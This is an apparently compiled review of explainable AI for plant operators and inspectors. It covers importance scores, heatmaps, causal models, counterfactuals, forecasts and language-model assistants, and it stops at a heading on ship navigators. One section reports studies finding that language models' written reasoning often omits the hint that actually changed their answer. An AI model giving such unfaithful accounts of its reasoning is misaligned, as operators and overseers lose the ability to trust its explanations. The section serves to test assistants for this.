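Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested attribution on sensor data with 14 control room operators. Eight worked in copper flotation, where air bubbles lift copper minerals out of ground ore, and six in pulp making, where a digester cooks wood until the fibres separate. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's evaluation protocol. The work was part of EXPLAIN, a European project led by ABB.

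The researchers first visited the plants to observe operators and learn what they needed. They then trained two forecasting models on the plants' historical data, one to predict copper concentration and the other to predict Kappa, a measure of how far the cooking has gone. Both were Temporal Fusion Transformers, which assign weights to sensors and to past moments as part of their normal operation. The importance scores shown to operators were these weights, not Shapley values.

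The dashboard had four views:

- an overview with the forecast and the sensor data
- a precision view, which indicated how accurate past forecasts had been
- a matrix of importance scores for the sensors
- trends for individual sensors, with the model's attention at each moment

For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room on a separate system, with one operator and two facilitators at a time. The sessions used three measures. For the subjective comparison, operators saw the views one by one and said aloud what they thought each showed, then compared them. To test forward simulatability, a facilitator covered the forecast with paper, and the operator used the explanations to point to where the hidden line would go. Interview questions and a five-point questionnaire measured satisfaction.

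Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Several misreadings came up at both plants:

| On the dashboard | Intended meaning | How some operators read it |
|---|---|---|
| High importance score | The model gave this sensor a lot of weight | This sensor will cause the forecast change |
| Precision intervals | How accurate past forecasts have been | Limits to keep the process within |
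| List of important sensors | Inputs that the model reads | Things that the model adjusts to improve results |

Operators who knew less about AI were the most likely to read importance as cause. This reading fits how operators normally think about a process, as a chain of causes and effects. It also puzzled the pulp operators, because past Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa, and Kappa doesn't cause itself. Past Kappa is still a useful statistical predictor because a slow process tends to stay near its recent value.

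Most participants thought the model adjusted the important features on its own, and a few believed it could act directly on the plant, for example by changing the reagents in the flotation tanks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were drawing on their experience of existing control functions, which do calculate a dose and then apply it. This misunderstanding is dangerous because an operator who thinks the AI is already dealing with a problem may wait instead of acting.

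Even operators who understood the matrix did not always accept it. Some disagreed with the model's priorities, and participants who looked through a sensor's readings and attention struggled to see why it had received its score. In the flotation case, the inputs included the day of the month, which operators never use and saw no reason to include.

Operators looked first at the sensors with high scores, so the matrix's one clear use was as a guide to what to check. The attention display added little because it mostly repeated information in the matrix.

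The best indication of how much operators relied on the explanations is whether they used them to predict the hidden forecast. Brorsson and colleagues report that only 2 of 7 pulp operators and 2 of 6 flotation operators used the scores or attention to do this. (These totals don't match the six pulp and eight flotation participants given elsewhere in the paper, but with either set of totals, it was fewer than a third of operators overall.) The rest predicted the process from the sensors they always study. All eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they needed, and follow-up questions showed that this was because the dashboard left out sensors they normally relied on.

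In this test, if the model's forecast is right, an operator who ignores the explanation but predicts the process well will also land on the hidden line and appear to have understood the AI. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones, because only someone who understands the model can predict its mistakes.

The study was small and had no group working without explanations. It did not measure situation awareness or decisions, so it can't show whether the scores helped or harmed anyone's work. The facilitators deliberately didn't explain the screens at first, to find out how operators interpreted them, so a short training session might clear up some of the confusion. It probably wouldn't clear up all of it, because operators generally still didn't use the precision intervals to judge the explanations after facilitators had explained them.

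More recent work supports the main finding. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts who reviewed explanations of recommended control settings consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. The researchers removed raw Shapley values, which did not help reviewers unfamiliar with the method. Reviewers also preferred "73% of max speed" to a figure in raw units, and "165 bar" to "166.8 bar".

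*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the EXPLAIN team, compares importance scores with counterfactuals for pulp operators. ITEA, the programme behind the project, reports in *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* that the flotation prototype has reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, which normally means a demonstration in a relevant environment. Two of the project's other tools have gone further, with one partner selling a vibration monitor and another using a visual inspection tool internally.

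### Factory inspectors with heatmaps

The strongest evidence for attribution comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They ran a randomised experiment in summer 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The participants were manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders who knew the products and had almost 14 years' experience on average. The final sample was 48 of the 56 participants, because six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every product.

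Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 pictures of printed circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each one. Everyone saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. The researchers told the workers that the AI could make mistakes but not how often. Workers in one group also saw a heatmap of the suspect areas.

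The table gives the group averages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of good boards approved and the percentage of defective boards rejected.

| Measure | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
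| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per picture | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down. Results were similar when the researchers added the excluded workers back to the analysis.

The heatmap reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, but nearly all the benefit came from reducing under-reliance. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 pictures, and on those the heatmap prevented about ten mistakes per worker. Without it, workers kept overruling the AI when it was correct, and did worse than the AI would have done alone. With it, they did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of them beat it.

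The AI was wrong about only five pictures. It marked three good boards as defective and missed two defects. Going by the percentages in the table, workers accepted 15 of 110 wrong verdicts without the heatmap and 4 of 130 with it. This improvement is statistically significant, but everyone saw the same five pictures, and a different five might have given a different result. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, which may have kept them more alert.

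Two features of the set-up probably made the heatmap especially useful. The AI had learned only from pictures of faultless boards and scored how similar a new picture was to them, so the heatmap marked the places where the board looked different. This showed the worker which component to check, and the reference picture next to the heatmap showed what that component should look like.

### Why pictures may suit attribution better

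Nobody has tested heatmaps and sensor scores on the same workers. The factory experiment measured decisions, while the field study mostly recorded what operators understood, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, differences between the tasks could explain much of the contrast.

An inspector who sees a coloured patch over a capacitor can check the AI's evidence in a few seconds by looking at the capacitor. A high score for the reactor's thermometer shows the operator where the AI's evidence came from, but the operator cannot tell from the temperature trend whether the thermometer is drifting.

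A picture is also visible all at once, whereas the copper and pulp operators had to find a sensor, remember its value, then scroll to another sensor to compare. In their normal work they would plot several variables on one trend chart. Timing matters too. A drop in coolant flow twenty minutes ago may matter more than anything happening now, but a single score per sensor doesn't show when the drop happened.

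The inspector can fail a board for a missing capacitor without knowing why it is missing, but the process operator needs to know the cause of a problem to decide what to do. Attribution only ranks the AI's inputs, so researchers have started combining Shapley values with causal diagrams to identify causes, as in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025).

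Even with pictures, the result doesn't carry over to every task. In 2024, Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% for those without. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than a missing component, so looking at the marked area may not show whether the AI is right.

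The marks also have to be in the right place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory with participants recruited through a university. In their first experiment, boxes around suspected faults cut the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%. But when a box marked a chocolate bar with no fault and the real fault was elsewhere, errors went up because people searched the rest of the picture less.

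### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

When a heatmap highlights the wrong readings, the model may have relied on those readings, or it may have relied on the right ones and the heatmap is inaccurate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and it matters even when the AI's answer is correct.

The basic test is to change a high-scoring input and see whether the output changes as much as the score implies. In the reactor example with one thermometer, replacing the coolant flow with typical past values lowers the risk by 40 points, from 70% to 30%. Doing the same to the temperature lowers it by 30 points, to 40%. These drops are in the same order as the Shapley scores of 35 and 25, but they are larger because part of the risk arises only when both readings are present, and that part is split between their scores.

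The test can mislead badly when there are two thermometers. Removing thermometer A changes nothing because the AI still has B, so A's 11.7 points look like an error. Removing both lowers the predicted risk by 30 points. Anyone running this test on plant data has to remove related readings together and watch for impossible combinations. A reactor with full coolant flow and a runaway temperature may never have occurred in the training data, so the model's output for it is weak evidence of how the model handles real upsets.

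To check robustness separately, a tester changes the readings by less than the instruments' normal noise. If the prediction stays the same but the ranking of the sensors changes, an operator should not rely on the ranking. A scrambling test replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers. If the explanation looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the model had learned.

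A tester can also compare several attribution methods on the same model. Müller and colleagues cite work in which different methods gave very different highlights for the same image classifier. But when Senoner and colleagues tried two more heatmap algorithms on their X-ray model, all three gave similar maps. Such agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since similar methods may share a weakness. If the maps differ, either at least one gives the wrong impression of the model or the methods measure different things under the same name.

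Industrial researchers often check attributions against a fault whose cause they know. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) compares Shapley values with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each input as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. For a fault in a reactor's cooling water, the variables with the highest scores clearly showed the fault's effect. For a change in the composition of a feed, the paper suggests that Shapley values may sometimes be more informative. The reasoning is that a fault disturbs nearby equipment most, while the control system absorbs its effects further away, so high scores should cluster near the source. In *ASTRO* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on industrial systems, a Shapley plot for one confirmed attack highlighted the level sensors under attack and the pumps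 connected to them.

These results help a maintenance team decide where to look, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because they test the model and the explanation together. If a model had learned to recognise the cooling fault from an accidental pattern in a distant sensor, a faithful explanation would point to that sensor and fail the check, while an unfaithful one could pass by pointing to the cooling water.

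An explanation should list only the readings that drove the AI's output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations using the variables operators consider essential give them a basis for judging predictions, even if the model relied on other variables. Such a display would be easier to read, and operators would probably like it more, but it could mislead them. If the reactor's AI had used only the main thermometer, and the display also listed coolant flow because operators expect to see it, the operator would think two instruments supported the warning when only one did, and would be less likely to suspect the thermometer. If operators need the coolant flow, the display should show it as a process reading, separate from the explanation of the AI's output.

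### When to choose attribution

Attribution is a good choice for visual inspection if, as in the Siemens factory, the heatmap marks a small area, the inspector can judge that area by eye, and a reference picture is available.

These explanations are also useful before operators see the system. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes process experts using importance scores to spot an input that has too much influence on the model's output, or none, and then working with the model's developers to correct the problem. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses Shapley values to check that a compressed-air controller had learned physically plausible responses.

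For control room operators, attribution is best treated as a pointer to readings worth checking. It should not be the only explanation, and in an eight-minute upset the coolant flow and second thermometer deserve the space more than a chart of scores. A plant that does want attribution on the operator's screen could ask for the following:

- The recommendation or prediction comes first, in one sentence, with the scores available on request.
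- Each score links to the sensor's trend, and operators can plot it together with other sensors of their choice.
- Redundant instruments count as one input.
- Inputs that mean nothing to operators, such as the day of the month, appear under a plain label like "calendar", so that the display stays honest about what the model used.
- The screen states whether the AI can change anything in the plant.
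- The supplier provides results of faithfulness and robustness tests on data from this plant, including upsets.

The wording also needs testing. The team can show the screen to a few operators who have never seen it and ask what "coolant flow: 35" means. If they say that low flow is causing 35% of the problem, the label needs to change before the system goes live.

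## Explanations that give causes, alternatives, forecasts or written reasons

An operator who learns that the coolant flow drove the AI's warning still has to work out what has failed and what to do about it. Other explanations address those questions more directly by giving a likely cause, a change that would avert the trip, a forecast of the temperature with and without the recommended action, or the AI's reasons in written sentences. Few tests of these explanations have involved operators, so much of the case for them is based on how they work.

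### Causal explanations

A causal explanation names what is wrong with the process and connects it to the readings on the screen, which makes it a level 2 explanation. Engineers usually build one from a fault tree, a process model or a Bayesian network.

- **Fault tree.** It starts from an unwanted event, such as a high temperature reading, and branches down to the failures that could produce it. At an "or" gate any one branch is enough, so either overheating or a bad thermometer will do. At an "and" gate everything has to fail together, as when the plant loses cooling only if both the main and the standby pump stop.
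- **Process model.** Physical equations give the readings the plant should show when nothing is wrong. A gap between the expected and measured values, called a residual, points to the sensors and equipment in that equation.
- **Bayesian network.** It links causes to symptoms with probabilities and revises the probability of each cause as evidence comes in.

In the reactor example, suppose plant records show that when the main thermometer climbs like this, the cause is lost coolant 20% of the time and a drifting thermometer 80% of the time. The network also needs to know how the other instruments behave under each fault:

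| Evidence | If the coolant has failed | If the thermometer is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow meter reads low | 95% | 5% |
| Second thermometer also reads high | 90% | 5% |

Bayes' rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | coolant failed) / P(evidence | thermometer drifting)

Before any check, the odds of a coolant failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A low flow reading is 19 times as likely if the coolant has failed, so the odds rise to 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. If the second thermometer also reads high, the odds go up by another factor of 18, and the probability reaches 99%. All four combinations look like this:

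| Coolant flow | Second thermometer | Coolant failed | Main thermometer drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 99% | 1% |
| Low | Normal | 33% | 67% |
| Normal | High | 19% | 81% |
| Normal | Normal | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The display can show the result in one line, such as "Coolant failure 99% likely: flow is low and both thermometers agree", and the operator can check each part against an instrument.

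The third row shows how this type of explanation can go wrong. The network identifies the main thermometer as the likely fault, but both thermometers read 188 °C, which is a reason to suspect real overheating. The reaction may be running too fast because someone added too much catalyst. The network doesn't include that cause, so the probabilities of the other two still add up to 100%. If the reactor is overheating, an operator who follows the explanation will leave the feed on. One safeguard is to check how well the evidence fits any of the listed faults. Normal flow with a high reading on the second thermometer has less than a 5% chance under either fault, so the display could show a message that no known fault explains the readings well.

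The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent once the fault is known. If both thermometers share a transmitter and it drifts, the second might read high 60% of the time instead of 5%. Its agreement would then multiply the odds by 1.5, not 18.

A process model has solved much the same problem on real equipment. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, where staff at a liquid sodium facility added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor. A diagnostic tool called PRO-AID compared the readings with equations for heat balance and heat transfer. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. The language model GPT-4 put the diagnosis into words and explained that the other faults would each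 have produced a different pattern. A one-minute delay would be acceptable for an operator with eight minutes to respond. But the demonstration used a single planted fault, and nobody measured whether the explanation helped an operator.

Physical models take a lot of work to build, and newer systems try to learn the causal links from plant data. The links they find depend on the algorithm. In *CausalTrace* (2025), two algorithms analysed the same eight variables from a prototype rocket assembly line, and one found 20 causal links while the other found 15. Users can pick a link, change the cause, and compare the predicted effect with data the system has not yet used. *CausalPulse* (2026) adds rules from process experts and discards any link that breaks them. This removes physically implausible links and brings the causal diagram closer to how operators understand the line, but it could also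 remove a real cause that the experts had not considered.

The evidence from operators is limited and mostly comes from nuclear simulators. In *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room*, Vilim, Grelle and colleagues (2017) assessed a support system with built-in fault detection, using two licensed reactor crews in a full-scale simulator. Two crews can give useful comments on a display, but they are too few to establish that it improves performance. An older experiment, *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, compared operators who were shown the causes and consequences of faults with a control group in a normally equipped control room. The aided group did better in at least some conditions. The researchers had been unsure what to expect, because the aid also gave operators one more system to understand and check. The next section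 covers a more direct test, a control room study of a decision aid built on an influence diagram, which extends a Bayesian network with actions and their value.

### Counterfactuals

To produce a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change to the AI's inputs that would change its output. If x is the present set of readings and f is the model, it looks for

the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = "no trip"

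The search for a counterfactual needs only the model, not any knowledge of the plant. This makes counterfactuals easy to generate, but it also causes most of their problems.

Suppose the reactor's decision aid projects the present rise eight minutes ahead and warns if the result is 200 °C or more. With the thermometer at 188 °C and rising by 1.5 °C a minute, the projection is 200 °C. The nearest counterfactual might be, "If the temperature were 187 °C, the AI would not predict a trip." This describes the model accurately, because 187 + 8 × 1.5 is 199. But a reactor at 187 °C would reach the trip limit only 40 seconds later, so the change that takes the projection below the warning threshold barely reduces the danger in the plant.

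A counterfactual explanation can describe a change the operator can't make, such as setting the temperature to 187 °C. Others might require more coolant than the pump can deliver, or a temperature that falls with full feed and no cooling. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) argues that in robotics and control, both the alternative state and the alternative action have to be physically possible.

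A physically possible change can still be bad advice, because the model may have learned a correlation that reverses cause and effect. For example, operators might open a backup coolant valve only when a reactor is already in trouble. An open valve is then correlated with trips in the historical data, and the counterfactual that removes the warning could be "close the backup valve". Doing so would clear the warning but cut off the remaining cooling.

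Counterfactuals also mix up past causes with advice about what to do next. "If the coolant pump had not stopped, there would be no trip" gives a cause, while "If you halve the feed now, there will be no trip" gives advice. *RACCER* (2023), a method for AI that makes a series of decisions, separates the two and concentrates on advice. It scores each alternative partly on whether the system can reach it from the present state, and on how certain the outcome is when events are partly random. Both criteria would be sensible requirements for a control room.

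On its own, a counterfactual mainly helps the operator predict the AI, which is level 3 awareness of the software, not of the reactor. This is still useful when an instrument is in doubt. An operator who reads "If the main thermometer read 180 °C, like the second one, the AI would predict no trip" learns that the whole warning depends on one sensor. If counterfactuals are used for advice about the process, the supplier should restrict the search to things the operator can change and run each suggestion through a process model before showing it.

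There is little evidence from operators. The closest work is the EXPLAIN project's 2025 comparison of counterfactuals and importance scores for pulp operators, but it was about interface design and doesn't settle whether counterfactuals lead to better decisions.

### Forecasts with and without the action

A forecast shows where the process is heading, so it directly supports level 3 situation awareness. The most useful version has two lines on one chart, one showing what happens if the operator changes nothing and the other what happens if the operator takes the AI's advice. Software produces the lines by running a process model forward from the current readings, once for each case.

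A rough heat balance shows how this works for the reactor. Suppose the reaction heats the contents by 4 °C a minute and the weakened coolant removes 2.5 °C a minute, leaving the rise of 1.5 °C a minute on the display. Halving the feed halves the heat from the reaction after a minute's delay. The temperature would climb to 189.5 °C during that minute, then fall by 0.5 °C a minute, reaching 186 °C eight minutes after the feed was cut.

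The same model gives a deadline. A feed cut takes a minute to work, so the operator has to cut the feed within seven minutes to keep the temperature under 200 °C. That leaves time to check the second thermometer, and a display that shows the deadline may prevent a hasty decision to cut the feed or to leave it alone.

The forecast is right only if the model starts from the plant's true state and the fault behaves as assumed. The table compares the forecast with two other possibilities that would give the same reading on the main thermometer when the forecast starts.

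| What is really happening | True temperature in 8 minutes, feed unchanged | True temperature in 8 minutes, feed halved now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling stays at its present weak level, as forecast | 200 °C, trip | 186 °C, falling |
| Cooling weakens further, to 1.5 °C a minute | Trip after about 5 minutes | 194 °C and still rising |
| Main thermometer is drifting, reactor is fine | 180 °C | Below normal, with lost production |

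In the second row, the operator takes the right action but may relax too early because the chart predicted a fall. In the third row, both lines on the chart are wrong from the first minute. A forecast display should therefore show the assumed fault and keep comparing its prediction with incoming readings.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports a large test of this kind of forecast, though without operators. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, had language models manage upsets in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard research benchmark. The software gave the model the time left before the plant reached each limit and a projection of what would happen if nobody acted. The model could also try an action in a simulator. A separate check then simulated the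 plant with and without the proposed action, and was set to block any action that would cause a trip when inaction would not.

The language models kept the plant within its limits in 153 of 156 runs, compared with 24 of 39 for the basic control system alone. In two of the three failures, the simulator didn't contain the real disturbance, so it predicted that certain actions were safe when they later contributed to a trip. Each action also passed its check individually, but the harm built up over a long sequence. Alhazmi expects an operator's simulator to have the same weakness, and writes that a person's familiarity with the particular plant is most valuable in such cases.

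### Explaining controllers that learned by trial and error

Forecasts matter most for AI that acts now for a later benefit. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the greatest total reward. Industrial companies are beginning to consider controllers that learn this way, and the controllers' individual moves can look like mistakes.

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to answer questions about a controller that ran two pumps feeding four connected water tanks, to keep the lower two at set levels. At one point, the level in one of these tanks moved away from its target before moving towards it. The software simulated the controller doing the opposite. This removed the wrong-way movement in that tank, but worsened it in the other and gave poorer control overall. A list of important inputs could not have shown this,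 because the explanation for the controller's action depended on its later effects.

The system handles three sorts of "what if" question. A user can ask about a specific setting, a different style of control, or another control rule altogether, such as switching a pump on and off. For a more "conservative" style, the software smooths the controller's actions:

new setting = previous new setting + α × (controller's setting − previous new setting)

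With α at 0.3, a jump from 2 to 3 volts becomes 2.3, then 2.51, then 2.66. Such gradual change is a reasonable meaning of "conservative" in steady running. In the reactor upset, an operator who asks for a conservative alternative probably means an early and deep feed cut, but the software would simulate a gradual one. The display needs to show which alternative the software simulated as well as the result.

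*TalkToAgent* also explains the expected reward, which it splits by objective and by time:

Q = expected sum over all future steps t of γᵗ × (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here each r is the reward for one objective, such as keeping one tank at its level, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9 with steps of 20 seconds. Eight minutes is 24 steps, so a reward eight minutes away counts for 0.9²⁴, or 8%, of an immediate one. A chart of expected reward shows an engineer what the controller is optimizing. But it would hide the period the reactor operator cares about, so operators need the forecast in degrees and minutes.

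In tests with 90 sample questions, the best version of the system chose the right type of explanation about 97% of the time. The evaluation tested whether the software matched questions to tools, generated working alternatives and described the charts sensibly. No operators took part. The method also needs a simulation model, which many plants don't have for every unit.

### Written reasons from language models

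A language model can put any of these explanations into sentences and answer follow-up questions. An assistant built on such a model collects sensor readings, alarms, procedures and perhaps another tool's diagnosis into a block of text, and the model generates an answer from it. The answer may support any of the three levels of situation awareness, depending on what the input contains.

Buyers should find out whether an assistant's language model makes the diagnosis or only describes one made by another tool. At Argonne, PRO-AID made the diagnosis and GPT-4 only described it, so anyone could check GPT-4's description against PRO-AID's output. In other assistants, the language model weighs the evidence itself, and there is no separate record of reasoning to check its explanation against.

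Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, launched in March and built on the company's existing control system, is a commercial example. Honeywell (2026) says it captures site-specific knowledge and uses language models to analyse data in real time and warn operators of coming problems. The company reports that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms would have occurred. In an earlier pilot on a coking unit at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, Honeywell reported that five events were forecast an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

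These are the vendor's claims. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeats the pilot figures but doesn't independently confirm them. A buyer would also need to know how many alarms the assistant missed, how many of its warnings were false, and whether operators made better decisions with it than without it. Five correct forecasts from six warnings would be a much better result than five from sixty. In 2024, Energy Connects' *Honeywell to power energy sector with new artificial intelligence solutions* described the assistant as integrating explainable AI. The launch announcement gives no example of an explanation and no measure of whether operators understood one.

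Independent work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested the answers and not the people using them:

- *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) asked three people with manufacturing equipment experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to rate an assistant's answers to six questions about use, troubleshooting and safety. It calls the study informal.
- *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) examined GPT-4o's answers in a case study. The model quoted readings accurately and flagged impossible ones, such as negative flow rates. The paper also claims a lower cognitive load for operators, which a study of answers can't show.
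- *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports strong performance on 60 diagnostic and explanatory questions, measured by whether the model classified each question correctly and called the right tool.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) say that this pattern is typical and that most evaluations of language models centre on automated tests. Their framework for nuclear power, from Idaho National Laboratory, adds human evaluation at every stage, including trials in which users do their actual tasks with the system. A plant considering an assistant could ask the vendor for the results of such a trial. Later experiments address whether a conversation makes people more willing to accept wrong advice than a dashboard does.

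### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A written explanation can be clear and plausible but leave out what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a language model the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). The models' answers to new questions shifted towards A, but their explanations gave other reasons for those answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models that write out long chains of reasoning (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The questions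 were exam-style, with no industrial data, and much stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to a plant assistant bought today. The test is still worth repeating on one.

For the reactor, the hint could be a shift log entry recording that the main thermometer is new and working well. Suppose the assistant diagnoses a drifting thermometer when the entry is missing and a loss of coolant when it is included, but gives only the flow and the temperature as reasons both times. The operator could not see that the diagnosis depended on a log entry, which may be out of date. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so a tester also has to repeat the question unchanged. Otherwise, ordinary variation in the answers could look like an effect of the hint.

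Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, a separate single-author study, used repeats of this kind to examine a related weakness. Seven current language models each diagnosed 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, first alone and then with the prediction of a small statistical model trained for the task:

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
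| Language models with the specialist's prediction | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| A perfect choice between the two in every case | 92.8% |

The language models did better with the specialist's predictions than without them, but worse than the specialist alone. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model had initially been wrong, and in 140 of them the language model did not adopt the correct diagnosis. In the 99 cases where the reverse was true, it switched to the specialist's wrong diagnosis 15 times. The prompt described the specialist's prediction as prior information rather than physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it, though the gap remained when Kim explicitly told them to decide between the two sources. The study collected diagnoses but not reasons, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. It does show that adding a fluent assistant to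 a good diagnostic tool can give operators worse answers than the tool alone, so a buyer should ask for the accuracy of both.

Good outcomes don't prove that the reasons given were right either. In Alhazmi's benchmark, a table of scripted rules kept the plant within its limits in the same upsets as the best language model, but it identified the cause in only 2 of 15, compared with all 15 for the language model. The four language model set-ups also intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no action, and the intervention did no harm in 41 of those 42. An operator who judged explanations by outcomes would therefore rarely learn that one had been wrong.

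Sometimes the written reasons visibly don't fit the conclusion. When Dave and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a healthy temperature sensor, it described a rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but someone who read only the reasons might have suspected the sensor. Later models probably write more coherently, which would make such a mismatch harder to spot without making the reasons any more faithful.

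CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models can make up plausible but false responses or data, and recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Every claim about the plant in a written reason should therefore link to the reading behind it. The diagnostic tool's output should stay on the screen beside the text so the operator can see when the two disagree.

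### Matching the explanation to the operator's question

| The operator's question | Type of explanation | Evidence from operators and inspectors | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I look at? | Process readings, with attribution as a pointer | Good for image inspection, from a randomised factory experiment; weak for control rooms, where operators often misread the scores | Does the mark or score lead to something the operator can verify? |
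| Why is this happening? | Causal explanation | Limited: small or old studies in nuclear simulators, plus the influence-diagram study | Which causes has the model left out? |
| What if something were different? | Counterfactual, restricted to possible actions and run through a process model | Very weak: interface design work with pulp operators | Would the change alter the process or only the AI's output? |
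| What happens next, with and without the action? | Forecast | Very weak: simulations without operators, and vendors' pilot figures | Which fault does the forecast assume, and do the readings still agree with it? |
| Any of these, in words | Written reasons from a language model | Very weak: ratings of answers by a few users, with no measure of operators' decisions | Does the text match the diagnostic tool, and does it mention what changed the answer? |

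## Whether seeing the AI's reasoning improves situation awareness

Researchers have tested whether licensed nuclear crews, ship navigators, pilots and engineering students understand more when a display shows what an automated system is doing and why. Most experiments tested transparency as a whole, so explanations were only part of what participants saw. The results conflict, partly because the experiments used different automation and partly because "awareness" sometimes meant knowing about the automated system and sometimes about the process.

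### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the three studies with the participants closest to real control room operators. All three used licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room.

The first two studies concerned automation that acts on individual components, such as interlocks, controllers and protections. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. In the reactor example, one might keep the feed valve shut while the coolant flow is low. On an ordinary display, the operator sees only that the valve stays closed when commanded to open. A transparent display would also show that the interlock is active and which condition has not been met. In both studies, crews appeared to perform better when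 the display showed what this kind of automation was doing.

In the third study, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures itself, with separate displays showing what it was doing. The benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency can make up for the harm that hidden automation causes at component level, but that developers should be cautious about assuming the same for software agents.

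Several differences between the studies could explain the result:

- **Where the information was.** Operators may have had to look away from the process to read the separate displays. A later review of transparency experiments also found that results varied with how far designers had built the information into the main displays.
- **How much there was to understand.** An interlock has a condition and an effect. A procedure has many steps, and an operator who knows that the automation has reached step 14 still doesn't know whether it is following the right procedure.
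- **What the crews already knew.** Licensed crews train on their procedures, so a display of the next step may tell them little. The state of an interlock is harder to guess.
- **What was left for the crew to do.** Once the automation performs the steps, the crew mostly watches, which risks putting them out of the loop.

The third study changed both the type of automation and the type of display, so it can't show which one mattered. A follow-up could put the same procedure automation on the ordinary process displays. If the benefit came back, the separate displays would have been the problem.

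Procedure automation also varies a great deal. Skraaning and colleagues describe computer-based procedures that track the current step, check that the operator has the right component and do calculations, while leaving the operator in charge. These procedures are much closer to a decision aid than a system that operates the plant is. Most AI decision aids fall between the two kinds of automation in these studies, because they take no action but reason about more than one component.

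These studies are good evidence about performance but weaker evidence about situation awareness.

### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

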